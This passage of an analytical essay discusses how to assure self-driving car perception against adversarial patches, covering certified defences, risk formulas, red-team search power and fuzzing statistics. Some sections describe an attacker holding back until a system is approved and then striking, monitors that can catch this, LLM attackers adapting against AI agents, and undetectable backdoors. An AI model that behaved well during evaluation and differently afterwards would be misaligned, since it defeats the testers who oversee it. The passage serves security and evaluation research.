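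MRCert scores lower because it provides a different guarantee. PatchCleanser certifies clean images before deployment, but a car on the road has no way to check whether an image is clean. If a patch has changed the unmasked label, at least one mask will restore the right one, and this disagreement rules out a certificate. The defence may still return the right label, but the car cannot verify the guarantee from the attacked image. Zhou and colleagues solve this by using up to four masks at once. On images changed by a real attack with 16-by-16-pixel patches, their method returned a correct and certified label for 35.1%, compared with none for PatchCURE. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, it did so for 24.8%.

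Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images this way took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. PatchCleanser took 38 to 40 hours. These speeds are fast enough for tests before approval but too slow for every frame of a moving car's video. The guarantees also weaken quickly with a second patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a competing method based on smoothing could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

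An object detector is harder to protect than a classifier because it has to find an unknown number of objects and locate them. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) adapts masking to this task. It divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out one side of each line, runs the detector on what is left, and removes duplicate detections. Some of these masks remove the attacker's whole patch, so the detector can still find an object in the visible part. For some objects, the defender can then prove that no patch within the stated limits can hide them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified defences for detectors still depend on strict assumptions, including a preset size and number of patches.

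### What an attacker can still do

ObjectSeeker's guarantee concerns hiding attacks, whereas the most successful attack on production cars so far used posters that made the cars see false signs. None of the proofs above covers an attacker who projects light, blurs the camera or interferes with the lidar. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of robustness certificates in general. A certificate for one measure of distance can guarantee little under another, and rotating or shifting an image may fall outside all the usual measures. For a full-size photograph with 150,528 values, a smoothing radius of 0.5 covers a uniform brightness change of only a third of a grey level.

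Cullen and colleagues also stress that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of answer, whether or not the answer is right. A classifier that labels every image a stop sign would get a certificate for each one. If an attacker has already altered an image enough to change its label, the wrong label can also get a certificate. Anyone who can see the certificates also learns where not to search for errors.

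These guarantees also apply only to single images, while a car sees a sign in many frames. If each frame independently had a 62% chance of being guaranteed, at least one of five frames would be guaranteed 99% of the time, but all five only 9% of the time. For a car that remembers signs, that would help against attacks that hide a sign but not much against attacks that create a false one. No proof yet covers the whole chain from several sensors through tracking and planning to the brakes.

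Defenders of certificates reply that partial protection is still protection. Cullen and colleagues accept this but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, turning certificates into "security theater". Their concern is a good reason to publish the threat set with every certificate, but a weak reason to omit the proof. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had only passed tests. A correct proof about one patch of up to 2% of the image still holds if someone invents a better patch of that size. The carmaker therefore knows in advance that the attacker has to use a bigger patch, a second one or a projector. A general assurance that a car resists stickers, with no proof or serious attempt to attack it, gives the carmaker no such information.

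## Which failure-rate claims keep their meaning when there is an attacker?

A robustness proof covers every input in its threat set, no matter how often anyone attacks. But most acceptance criteria for vehicles are rates, such as deaths per hour, and a rate is meaningful only if something determines the probability of the events it counts. In ordinary driving, traffic and weather determine that probability. When there is an attacker, whether anything determines it depends on the claim.

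| Claim | What fixes the probability | When the claim stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| The natural failure rate is $\mu$ | The operational distribution | Someone arranges the scenes |
| An attacker who tries $N$ random changes succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$ | The random process that generates the changes | The attacker starts choosing changes instead of drawing them |
| This poster succeeds in a share $s$ of encounters | The tester's choice of places, weather and vehicles | The attacker redesigns the poster or picks the place |
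| The fleet met $k$ attacks per million miles | What attackers decided to do in that period | They decide differently |

A claim about the natural failure rate needs only the qualifier "in unattacked driving" to keep its meaning when there is an attacker. For example, Waymo's injury record stays accurate even if someone can print a patch that fools its cars, because the record describes the traffic the cars actually encountered.

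The claim about random changes applies to a vandal who sprays paint on signs without checking how cars react. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of causing an error, the probability that $N$ attempts cause no errors is $(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one error in 3,000 attempts is 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. An attacker who already knows a flaw, such as the secret 40-pixel pattern, needs only one attempt.

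The formula requires the value of $p$ for the scene under attack, and an average over many scenes can be a poor substitute. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the noise-trained network got 0.9% of randomly changed images wrong. If every image had this same $p$, at least one of 100 random attempts on an image would succeed about 60% of the time. But if the network gets 0.9% of the images wrong after any change and never gets the rest wrong, 100 attempts are no better than one, and the attacker succeeds 0.9% of the time.

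The value of $p$ also depends on how likely the tester considers each change, and usually nobody knows the right distribution. The method in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns a deliberately pessimistic distribution instead of assuming one. This makes the estimate more cautious, but also closer to a worst-case claim. If the distribution could put all its weight on the most damaging change, the estimate would equal the worst case.

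A test of one fixed attack is much like a mileage test. Suppose a tester prints one poster, draws 60 junctions at random from a list, and drives past the poster once at each. If the car never reacts to it, the 95% upper limit on $s$ is about 5%. This limit applies to anyone who uses the same poster at a randomly chosen junction on the list. But it is consistent with the poster always working at one junction in 20, and an attacker who finds such a junction would succeed there every time.

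The last claim in the table describes past attacks. If a fleet records two attacks in 100 million miles, the rate was 0.02 per million miles, assuming that the operator noticed every attack. Treating attacks like random accidents would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.06 per million miles. That limit applies to next year only if as many people attempt attacks, with designs no better than last year's. A video of a poster that works could attract more attackers and give them a better design within a day.

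### What counts as one trial?

All these claims depend on the number of trials, which is easy to overcount in video. At 30 mph, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures one every 45 centimetres. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres, so they count one frame for every one to ten metres driven. Even so, they estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human perception would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

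Spacing frames out by distance does not make their errors independent if the cause of the errors stays in view. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, gives two reasons a system might misjudge another car's position. Errors due to rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, but errors due to the car's reflective paint are not, because the same paint is in every frame. An adversarial patch also stays in view across frames, so the errors it causes are not independent either.

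Medical researchers have the same problem when they treat whole clinics instead of individual patients, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. The standard correction, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains, uses the correlation $\rho$ between members of the same group. For $n$ observations in a group, the variance of the estimate is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

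$$1+(n-1)\rho,$$

so the group is worth only $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent observations. For 400 frames of one approach to a sign, that is 80 trials if $\rho = 0.01$, ten if $\rho = 0.1$, and two if $\rho = 0.5$.

In the simulated stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, each detection rate came from at least 400 video frames covering no more than five metres of road. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' rule, those frames count as at most five trials. The rates accurately describe the filmed approaches, but they are weak evidence about detection on another day or street.

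Repeated drives past the same patch can be just as redundant. In the car-park tests by Wang and colleagues, the three runs of each combination of attack, network, car and sign always agreed. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes this extreme case, in which all members of a group are identical and measuring more than one adds nothing. Counting all 90 runs as trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 13% on the success rate of such patches. Counting only the 30 combinations gives about 20%, and even that treats different patches from the same published method as independent.

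For a claim about one poster, each trial should therefore be an encounter, meaning one vehicle's whole approach to the attacked object. For a claim about an attack class, such as printed patches, each trial should be a separately designed patch, and measuring one patch well may take many encounters.

A failure rate counted over encounters also reflects the order of the errors, which a rate counted over frames leaves out. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Two attacks that each hide a vehicle in 20% of frames can therefore have very different results if one scatters the misses and the other puts them all in the last second before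 braking.

A similar mistake is to multiply the failure rates of two subsystems as if they were independent. If two networks each fail in one scene in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together in one scene in 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different data, designs and starting weights on simple image tasks, but the correlation between their errors was still close to 0.6. At that correlation, the two networks would fail together in about six scenes in 100,000, which is 6,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. The correlation could be different for networks that fail so rarely, but an attacker can raise it by designing one patch to fool both.

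### Adding attacks to the failure rate

A regulator might prefer a single number that covers all harm, whether or not there is an attacker. Let $r_0$ be the natural rate of deaths per vehicle-hour. Let $a$ be the number of encounters with an attack per vehicle-hour, $s$ the share of these encounters in which the attack succeeds, and $h$ the average number of deaths per success. The total rate is

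$$r = r_0 + a\,s\,h.$$

Suppose that half of all attacks succeed and that one success in 100 kills someone, so $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$. The EU's indicative limit is $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. Even if the car never causes a death in ordinary driving, it stays within this limit only if

$$a \le \frac{10^{-7}}{0.5\times 0.01} = 2\times10^{-5},$$

or one encounter per 50,000 vehicle-hours. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day reaches that with one encounter every five days.

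One poster could cause far more encounters than that. If 1,000 of the fleet's cars pass it in a day, the formula predicts five deaths. That is as many as the limit allows in 50 million hours, or almost 14 years of this fleet's driving, though an operator would presumably stop the service after the first crash.

Better perception helps, but it does not make the total rate predictable. If the manufacturer cuts $s$ to 0.05, the fleet can have two encounters a day and stay within the limit. The attacker can cancel this improvement by choosing a busier road or putting up more posters. A test before approval can estimate $s$ for a particular attack, and crash data can help estimate $h$, but $a$ depends on what people decide to do later.

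The attacker also influences $s$ and $h$. Suppose a poster succeeds 10% of the time at a quiet junction, where each success causes 0.001 deaths on average, and 90% of the time at a busy junction, where each success causes 0.019. If half of the encounters happen at each junction, the averages are again $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, and their product is 0.005 deaths per encounter. The true average is 0.0086, because the attack succeeds more often where each success causes more deaths. An attacker who always picks the busy junction causes 0.0171 deaths per encounter, more than three times the original estimate.

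Existing risk assessments for vehicle perception do not give a value for $a$. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the car industry's methods for analysing safety hazards and security threats. One threat it assesses is a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network detect an empty road. It rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. These ratings help an engineer decide what to work on first, but feasibility describes how hard an attack is, and an easy attack can be rare if few people want to carry it out.

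### Can an attack have a probability?

Terrorism analysts argued about the same formula after 2001. They multiplied its three factors, which they called threat, vulnerability and consequence, to decide which parts of US infrastructure to protect first. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the product ignores correlations between the factors, as with the two junctions. Cox also objected to estimating the probability of an intelligent opponent's action directly, without modelling how the opponent pursues a goal and responds to new information.

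In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly criticised the government's assessment of bioterrorism risk, in which experts estimated the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. The committee accepted this treatment for natural disasters but called it "a fundamental problem" for terrorists, who adapt to the defences they see. For decisions this complex, it wrote, the probability of the adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also rejected the calculation for repeated attacks, because all the assumptions would change after the first attack. Likewise, $a$ would change after the first widely reported poster attack on a robotaxi.

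An opponent who learns the estimate can make it wrong. In an example from *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks that the experts ranked as most likely have a probability of zero. Another attacker trusts the experts and chooses the attack they consider most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have predicted the attack just as well, because the attacker would have followed that ranking too.

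Their main example shows that the problem remains if the estimate is secret. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A success kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so the defender might put everything into stopping B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

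| What the attacker can find out first | Defence against B only | Defence split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attacker chooses B is 1 in the first row, 0.6 in the second and 0.42 in the third, where the attacker chooses A if both plans will work. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out cannot know which probability is right. Brown and Cox recommend keeping all the possible probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here is the split defence.

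An attacker can do this kind of research by testing patches in private on the same model of car. The average success rate in the car-park tests was 6.67%, but an attacker who first tried every patch and then used only one that had worked would have succeeded in every recorded run of that patch. The value of $s$ for attacks that people actually carry out may therefore be much higher than the average over attacks a tester tries.

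Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, defended the formula by arguing that every probability depends on the assessor's current knowledge. They saw a probability of attack as no different in this respect from a probability of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. An assessor can certainly form a belief about whether someone will attack. But Brown and Cox argue that the attack will depend on the attacker's knowledge, so a defender who plans around a single estimate may be badly prepared even if the experts who made it were unbiased.

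### Modelling the attacker's decision

*Adversarial risk analysis* keeps the probability but calculates it from a model of the attacker's decision. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) developed the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* by combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies the method to attacks from inside an organisation, the combination addresses weaknesses in both. Conventional risk analysis cannot represent an opponent's strategic thinking, and game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs.

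The calculation has four steps when the attacker can see the defence before choosing an attack:

1. The defender writes down the attacker's options and describes her uncertainty about what the attacker wants, believes and can afford.
2. She draws one possible attacker at random from this description and works out which attack that attacker would prefer against a given defence.
3. She repeats this many times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack is its estimated probability.
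4. She does the same for each possible defence and picks the one with the best expected result.

Suppose 100 people a year could put up an adversarial poster. An attempt costs each person \$2,000, counting materials and risk, and a poster that works is worth $V$ dollars to that person. They attack if $sV$ is greater than 2,000, where $s$ is the success rate. The carmaker doesn't know each person's $V$, so it treats every value between 0 and 10,000 as equally likely. At $s = 0.5$, people with $V$ above 4,000 attack, so the carmaker expects 60 attackers and 30 successful posters a year. A new filter that cuts $s$ to 0.25 leaves only the 20 people with $V$ above 8,000. Because the filter deters two thirds of the attackers as well as halving the success rate, the expected number of successful posters falls to five a year. A calculation that held the attack rate $a$ fixed would have predicted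 15.

But the result depends heavily on the range of $V$. If $V$ can be as high as 40,000, the filter reduces the number of attackers only from 90 to 80, and successful posters fall from 45 to 20. No test of the car can show which range is right. The figure of 100 potential attackers is also an assumption.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that the attack probability is the hardest quantity to obtain. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty. The defender may not know how an attack will turn out, such as whether a poster will work on a wet evening. She may also not know the attacker's aims and resources, or how the attacker makes decisions. One attacker might calculate the best move, while another copies an attack from the internet. The method can combine several models of the attacker's decision-making, each with its own weight.

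*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) gives a numerical example in which a defender and an attacker move at the same time. The defender is 80% sure that the attacker is of a type smart enough to analyse her decision. After 1,000 simulations, one defence has an expected value of 77 and the other 15, so the choice is clear even though she doesn't know who the attacker is. To predict the smart type, however, she has to estimate what he thinks she will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Rios and colleagues stop when the defender has no more information and use a neutral distribution for whatever remains.

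A defender who believes that the attacker doesn't respond to her decisions can also estimate each attack's probability from past attacks. Banks and colleagues do this by counting how often the attacker has used each attack and adding a starting count to each, so that attacks not yet seen don't get a probability of zero. With two recorded sticker attacks, no projector attacks and a starting count of one for each, the next attack is a sticker with probability 3/4. A forecast made this way from a fleet's record applies only to an attacker who would not switch to a projector after the manufacturer blocks stickers.

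Cox and the National Research Council also want analysts to model attackers as decision-makers, so adversarial risk analysis answers much of their criticism. The remaining disagreement is about how cautious to be. Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a version in which the attacker sees the defences and chooses the attack that does the most damage. The Council acknowledges that this is very conservative but considers it good management. Banks and colleagues reply that opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating, so planning for the worst makes protection expensive.

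Banks and colleagues' argument is good when a company is dividing a fixed budget between defences, because a rough idea of who might attack is better than none. It is much weaker for an approval limit of $10^{-7}$, because a manufacturer could meet the limit by assuming fewer or less motivated attackers, without changing the car, and no amount of driving before approval could disprove that assumption. An overall failure rate that includes attacks therefore depends as much on a judgement about people as on measurements of the vehicle, and an approval document that contains one should state the assumed value of $a$ beside it.

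### What an attacker can do after approval

Even a perfect record of attacks up to the day of approval would not limit what happens the day after. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves this for an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed. Let

- $p$ be the probability of a failure in one trial without an attack,
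- $v$ be the higher probability of a failure in one trial while the attack is active,
- $H$ be the number of trials after approval that nobody monitors, and
- $\gamma$ be the highest acceptable probability that the test fails to approve an unattacked system.

The attacker can then cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma).$$

The proof compares a system that has no attacker with one whose attacker waits until the system is approved. Before approval, the tester sees the same results in both cases and so makes the same decision at the same time. The system without an attacker passes with probability at least $1-\gamma$, so the other does too. After approval, each of the attacked system's $H$ trials fails with probability $v$ instead of $p$. The bound is the extra risk per trial multiplied by the number of trials and the probability of approval.

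Suppose a trial is one car's drive through a certain junction. The car misreads the stop sign there once in a million drives, but half the time if a certain patch is on the sign. If the test approves at least 95% of unattacked systems and 1,000 cars pass through after approval, the expected number of extra failures is at least

$$1{,}000 \times (0.5 - 0.000001)\times 0.95 \approx 475.$$

Lengthening the test or lowering the allowed failure rate doesn't change this, as long as unattacked systems still pass 95% of the time. A test strict enough to reject half of those systems would reduce the number to about 250, but only because fewer cars would be on the road.

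The bound depends on four assumptions. While waiting, the attacker must not change anything the tester sees, including patterns across trials. The attacker must learn of the approval before the next chance to act and must still be able to attack afterwards. The approval must also be irrevocable, with nobody checking later results. An attacker with a poster can easily meet the first three, because the poster can be kept hidden during the tests, approvals are usually public, and the roads remain open. The last assumption is the least realistic, because operators and regulators keep watching vehicles after approval.

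The theorem also treats $v$ as given. It does not show that a patch with a 50% success rate exists for any particular car, and if no attack raises the failure rate, the bound is zero. Because the theorem holds $v$ fixed, "whatever the test" refers only to tests that decide whether to approve a system. If a search finds the patch before approval and the manufacturer fixes the weakness, this can reduce both $v$ and the damage that a waiting attacker can do. Singh's experiments showed that attackers could start after approval and cause many more violations, but they used simulated robots and software agents and did not involve vehicle perception.

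Singh also shows why a pass rate alone is not enough to compare two tests. Suppose both approve 95% of unattacked systems within 100 trials, one after ten trials and the other after 90. With $v = 0.5$, an attacker who waits for approval can expect about 43 failures in the rest of the 100 trials under the first test and about five under the second. If approval permits another 1,000 unmonitored trials, approving later gives no protection during those additional trials.

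Monitoring after approval removes one of the theorem's assumptions. Singh describes a monitor that compares the running count of failures with a reference rate and permanently stops the system when the evidence of a higher rate is strong enough. Suppose the natural and reference rates are both 10%, an attack raises the rate to 50%, and the allowed probability of a false alarm is 5%. Over 1,000 trials, the expected number of extra failures is at most 79 with monitoring, compared with at least 380 without it when $\gamma = 0.05$. Over 100,000 trials, it is at most 916 with monitoring and at least 38,000 without it. The upper limits hold even if the attacker knows the monitor's rule and can see its current reading.

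Monitoring is much less useful for rare events. At a reference rate of one in a million, Singh's formula gives no useful limit for the first 125,000 trials, because it allows more failures than there are trials. The monitor would normally stop the system after a handful of failures, but each of those failures could be a death. An operator would do better to monitor something that happens earlier and more often, such as a car reacting to a stop sign that is not on its map. That works only if someone records these events reliably and has the authority to stop the fleet.

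## What does a failed search for attacks show?

A carmaker can hire a team to attack its perception system before approval. A printed patch that makes the car miss a stop sign shows that the system has a weakness. But if the team finds no successful attack in three months, the system may be sound, or the team may have missed a weakness.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this asymmetry applies to all of computer security. Observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because security means that bad outcomes will not happen at any time in the future. If someone predicts that a password will be guessed, a correct guess would confirm the prediction, but no number of years without one would refute it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't settle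 whether the password is secure.

Claims about defences have the same problem. A single patch that gets past a filter refutes the claim that the filter is enough to protect the car. But no evidence can refute the claim that the car needs the filter, because that would take a car known to be secure without it, and no observation can show that a car is secure. Herley concludes that new evidence can add defences to a list of requirements but can never remove one, so useless defences accumulate.

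Proofs do not remove the asymmetry, because a proof describes a model of the system. Herley and van Oorschot stress in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that only observation can show how well a model matches reality. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof covered confidentiality but left out small differences in running time. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from those differences.

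Herley accepts claims that state their conditions and the evidence that would refute them. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because one can always say that an attacker who failed wasn't motivated enough. A better claim would be that four engineers with a printer and a car of the same model will not find, within 30 days, a patch that hides a stop sign on half of all approaches. Finding such a patch would refute the claim, and a failed search would support it. Extending the claim to a larger team or a longer search requires an assumption about how the chance of success grows with effort.

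### Effort in place of time

Bev Littlewood, one of the developers of conservative Bayesian inference, had proposed a way to measure this in the early 1990s. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by the probability that it runs for a given time without failing. Time is a poor measure for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. They replaced it with the attacker's effort, which could combine money, time, skill and experience, including practice on a different copy of the system. If $E$ is the effort that the next breach will take, the counterpart of reliability is

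$$R(e) = \Pr[E > e],$$

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort $e$.

$R(e)$ describes the system's resistance independently of how often anyone attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues treat the rate at which attackers spend effort as a separate problem, which is harder to get data on and depends heavily on the setting. A tester can therefore report $R(e)$ without guessing the number of attacks per vehicle-hour.

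In the simplest model, each unit of effort has the same small chance of success, regardless of earlier effort. Then $R(e) = e^{-\lambda e}$, where $\lambda$ is the breach rate per unit of effort, and the rule of three applies. A hundred expert-days without a breach give a 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ of 0.03 per day. At that rate, ten more days of the same kind of work would have a 26% chance of producing a breach.

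Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the rate is constant. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would lower the rate as those ideas run out, but they also learn from their failures, which would raise it. Only experiments could show whether the two effects cancel out. If learning has the larger effect, the 26% is too low.

A constant rate implies that a hundred people who each spend a day are as dangerous as one person who spends a hundred days, which Littlewood and colleagues question. An attacker may also invent an attack that nobody had imagined, so attacks have no fixed distribution comparable to the operational distribution. Some systems may withstand unlimited effort, in which case $R(e)$ never falls to zero.

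Littlewood and colleagues concluded that they were far from a theory that could assign numbers to real systems. They suggested having "tame" attackers attack a test system and recording their effort. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to hypothesize that attacks go through three phases. If so, a single constant rate is unlikely to describe a whole attack.

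The two approaches are compatible because measuring effort doesn't involve claiming that a car is secure, which is the claim Herley rules out. The measurement supports statements that another team could test, such as "a team like this one has at most a 26% chance of success in ten more days". Herley also considers probabilistic models very useful in practice if they include realistic limits on attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs.

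### How hard did the team look?

The *search budget* is the effort a tester allows for finding an attack, in queries, computing time, expert days, equipment and access. *Search power* is the probability that a search with this budget finds a weakness of a given kind if there is one. It can vary by kind, so a team with a good printer and no projector might have high power to find weaknesses to printed patches and none to find weaknesses to projected light.

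Suppose testers search 200 perception systems for a weakness to printed patches, and half of the systems have it. A search with a power of 0.9 finds the weakness in 90 of the 100 weak systems and misses it in ten. It therefore finds nothing in 110 systems, of which ten, or 9%, are weak. A search with a power of 0.3 misses 70 weak systems, so it finds nothing in 170, of which 41% are weak.

In general, if $q$ is the probability of a weakness before the search and $w$ is the search power, the probability after a failed search is

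$$\frac{q(1-w)}{q(1-w) + (1-q)}.$$

The two reports could contain the same sentence, "we found no successful attack", although one leaves more than four times as much doubt as the other. The remaining doubt also depends on how likely a weakness was before the search. If 90% of systems are weak, a failed search with power 0.9 still leaves a 47% chance of a weakness.

Repeating a search can raise its power. If each of ten searches has a 30% chance of finding an existing weakness, and their successes are independent, at least one will find it 97% of the time. But if the method always finds the same 30% of weaknesses and never finds the rest, ten searches have no more power than one. If the chance that a weakness exists was 50% beforehand, it is still 41% after all ten fail. A tester may therefore gain more power by hiring a second team with different ideas than by giving the first team more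 time.

An experiment with language models shows the effects of both budget and variety. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three models attack AI agents, which complete tasks for a user, in 21 scenarios. An attacking model could read the defender's earlier responses and change its approach. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round, so a tester who stopped there would have seen almost no successful attacks. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9–16.8% of the time. A constant chance of roughly 0.5% to 1.2% per round would produce the same totals, so the totals alone don't show how much the attackers gained from adapting.

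Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone. They also used three times the budget, so some of this gain may have come from extra attempts rather than variety among the models.

By this measure, the car-park tests on production cars were unlikely to find weaknesses that only a patch tuned to the car's responses would reveal.

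### Testing the searchers

An evaluator can estimate the power of a human team by testing the team on weaknesses she already knows about, since nobody can calculate that power from first principles. She might train 20 versions of a perception network so that each misreads stop signs carrying a particular patch, then give them to the team without revealing the patches. If the team finds 18 of the 20 weaknesses, the best estimate of its power is 0.9.

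Twenty planted weaknesses is a small sample, though. The 95% lower limit on the power is about 0.72, because a team with that power would find 18 or more of the 20 about 5% of the time. If the power is 0.72 and the odds of a weakness were even before the search, a failed search leaves a 22% chance of a weakness instead of 9%. Even finding all 20 gives a lower limit of only 0.86. To show a power of at least 0.9, the team would have to find 29 out of 29, and to show at least 0.99, 299 out of 299.

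These limits apply to real weaknesses only if they are as hard to find as the planted ones, and planted ones may well be easier. The evaluator can plant only what she can think of, and the searchers have probably read the same papers. (A determined evaluator could also go too far in the other direction, since the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are weaknesses that no efficient tester can find.)

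*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents, gives some idea of how large the difference might be. It tests whether agents can break defences that protect image classifiers against small changes to the image. For each defence, an agent received the code and had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell to less than half its value without an attack. The benchmark included 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 "homework" versions, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

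An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the homework defences but only 13% of the real ones. An agent based on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the homework defences and 21% of the real ones. An evaluator who chose between these agents by their homework scores would have picked the one that did worse on real defences.

The comparison is indirect because the homework versions are simplified copies of real defences, not planted weaknesses. The percentages also only approximate the search's power to find weaknesses, because some of the real defences may have none within the allowed limit, and failing to break those is the correct result.

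Another reason to distrust a failed search is that the agent may never have launched a real attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences. In 20 of those cases, it never got the defence running in the form that an attack needs. In nine more, it couldn't make the defence differentiable, so it couldn't calculate which changes to an image would help the attack. Nearly three quarters of its failures therefore came before any real attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Those failures came from trouble with old code and are hardly any evidence of robustness. Anyone reporting a failed search should therefore state how far each attempt got.

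An evaluator could also test the team on a real weakness by giving it an old software version with a flaw that was discovered later. This is closer to the real task, but it still leaves out the flaws that nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to find. Böhme similarly recommends improving security tools in general by finding a weakness that a tool missed, repairing both the system and the tool, and repeating the process. This can improve the tool, but it will never make the tool catch every weakness.

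### Statistics of what nobody has found yet

*Fuzzing* is automated software testing in which a program generates many inputs, runs the software on them and records any crashes. Because fuzzers can run thousands of tests per second and often find nothing, researchers have developed statistical methods for deciding when to stop. These methods estimate the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input will trigger a bug when none has appeared so far.

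Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecology. A biologist who has caught many species only once can expect to find more, while one who keeps catching the same species has probably seen most of what the trap can catch. In fuzzing, a "species" is a behaviour of the program, such as running a particular piece of code. If $f_1$ behaviours have appeared exactly once in $n$ inputs, the estimated probability that the next input shows a new behaviour is

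$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

With 20 such behaviours in 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 0.2%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

To see why it works, suppose that each input shows one behaviour and that the $n$ inputs are in random order. The last input shows a new behaviour exactly when no other input in the sample shows that behaviour. There are $f_1$ such inputs, and each of the $n$ is equally likely to come last, so the probability is $f_1/n$. The next input from the same source has about the same chance of showing a new behaviour. A first bug would also be a new behaviour, so this chance is an upper limit on the residual risk.

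Real inputs run many pieces of code at once, which inflates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a new part of the program and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The formula then gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the three inputs that run code no other input runs, and get 0.03. In tests on eight real programs with blindly generated inputs, the median error of their estimates was a fifth of the older formula's.

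All of this depends on the shuffle, which is valid only if the inputs' order doesn't matter. But most modern fuzzers are adaptive. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. *STADS* reports that the resulting bias is large at first and shrinks as discoveries become rarer.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that formulas designed for blind fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls to the allowed level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls that far.

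Correcting for the bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators for adaptive fuzzing on the same eight programs, in 24-hour campaigns. One typically underestimated the probability of new behaviour by a factor of about 2,600. For the program libpcap, where the true figure was about 2%, its estimate was too low by a factor of almost 200,000. Errors in this direction make an unsafe program look safe. The other two estimators typically gave figures about 70 and 33 times too high, which wastes testing time.

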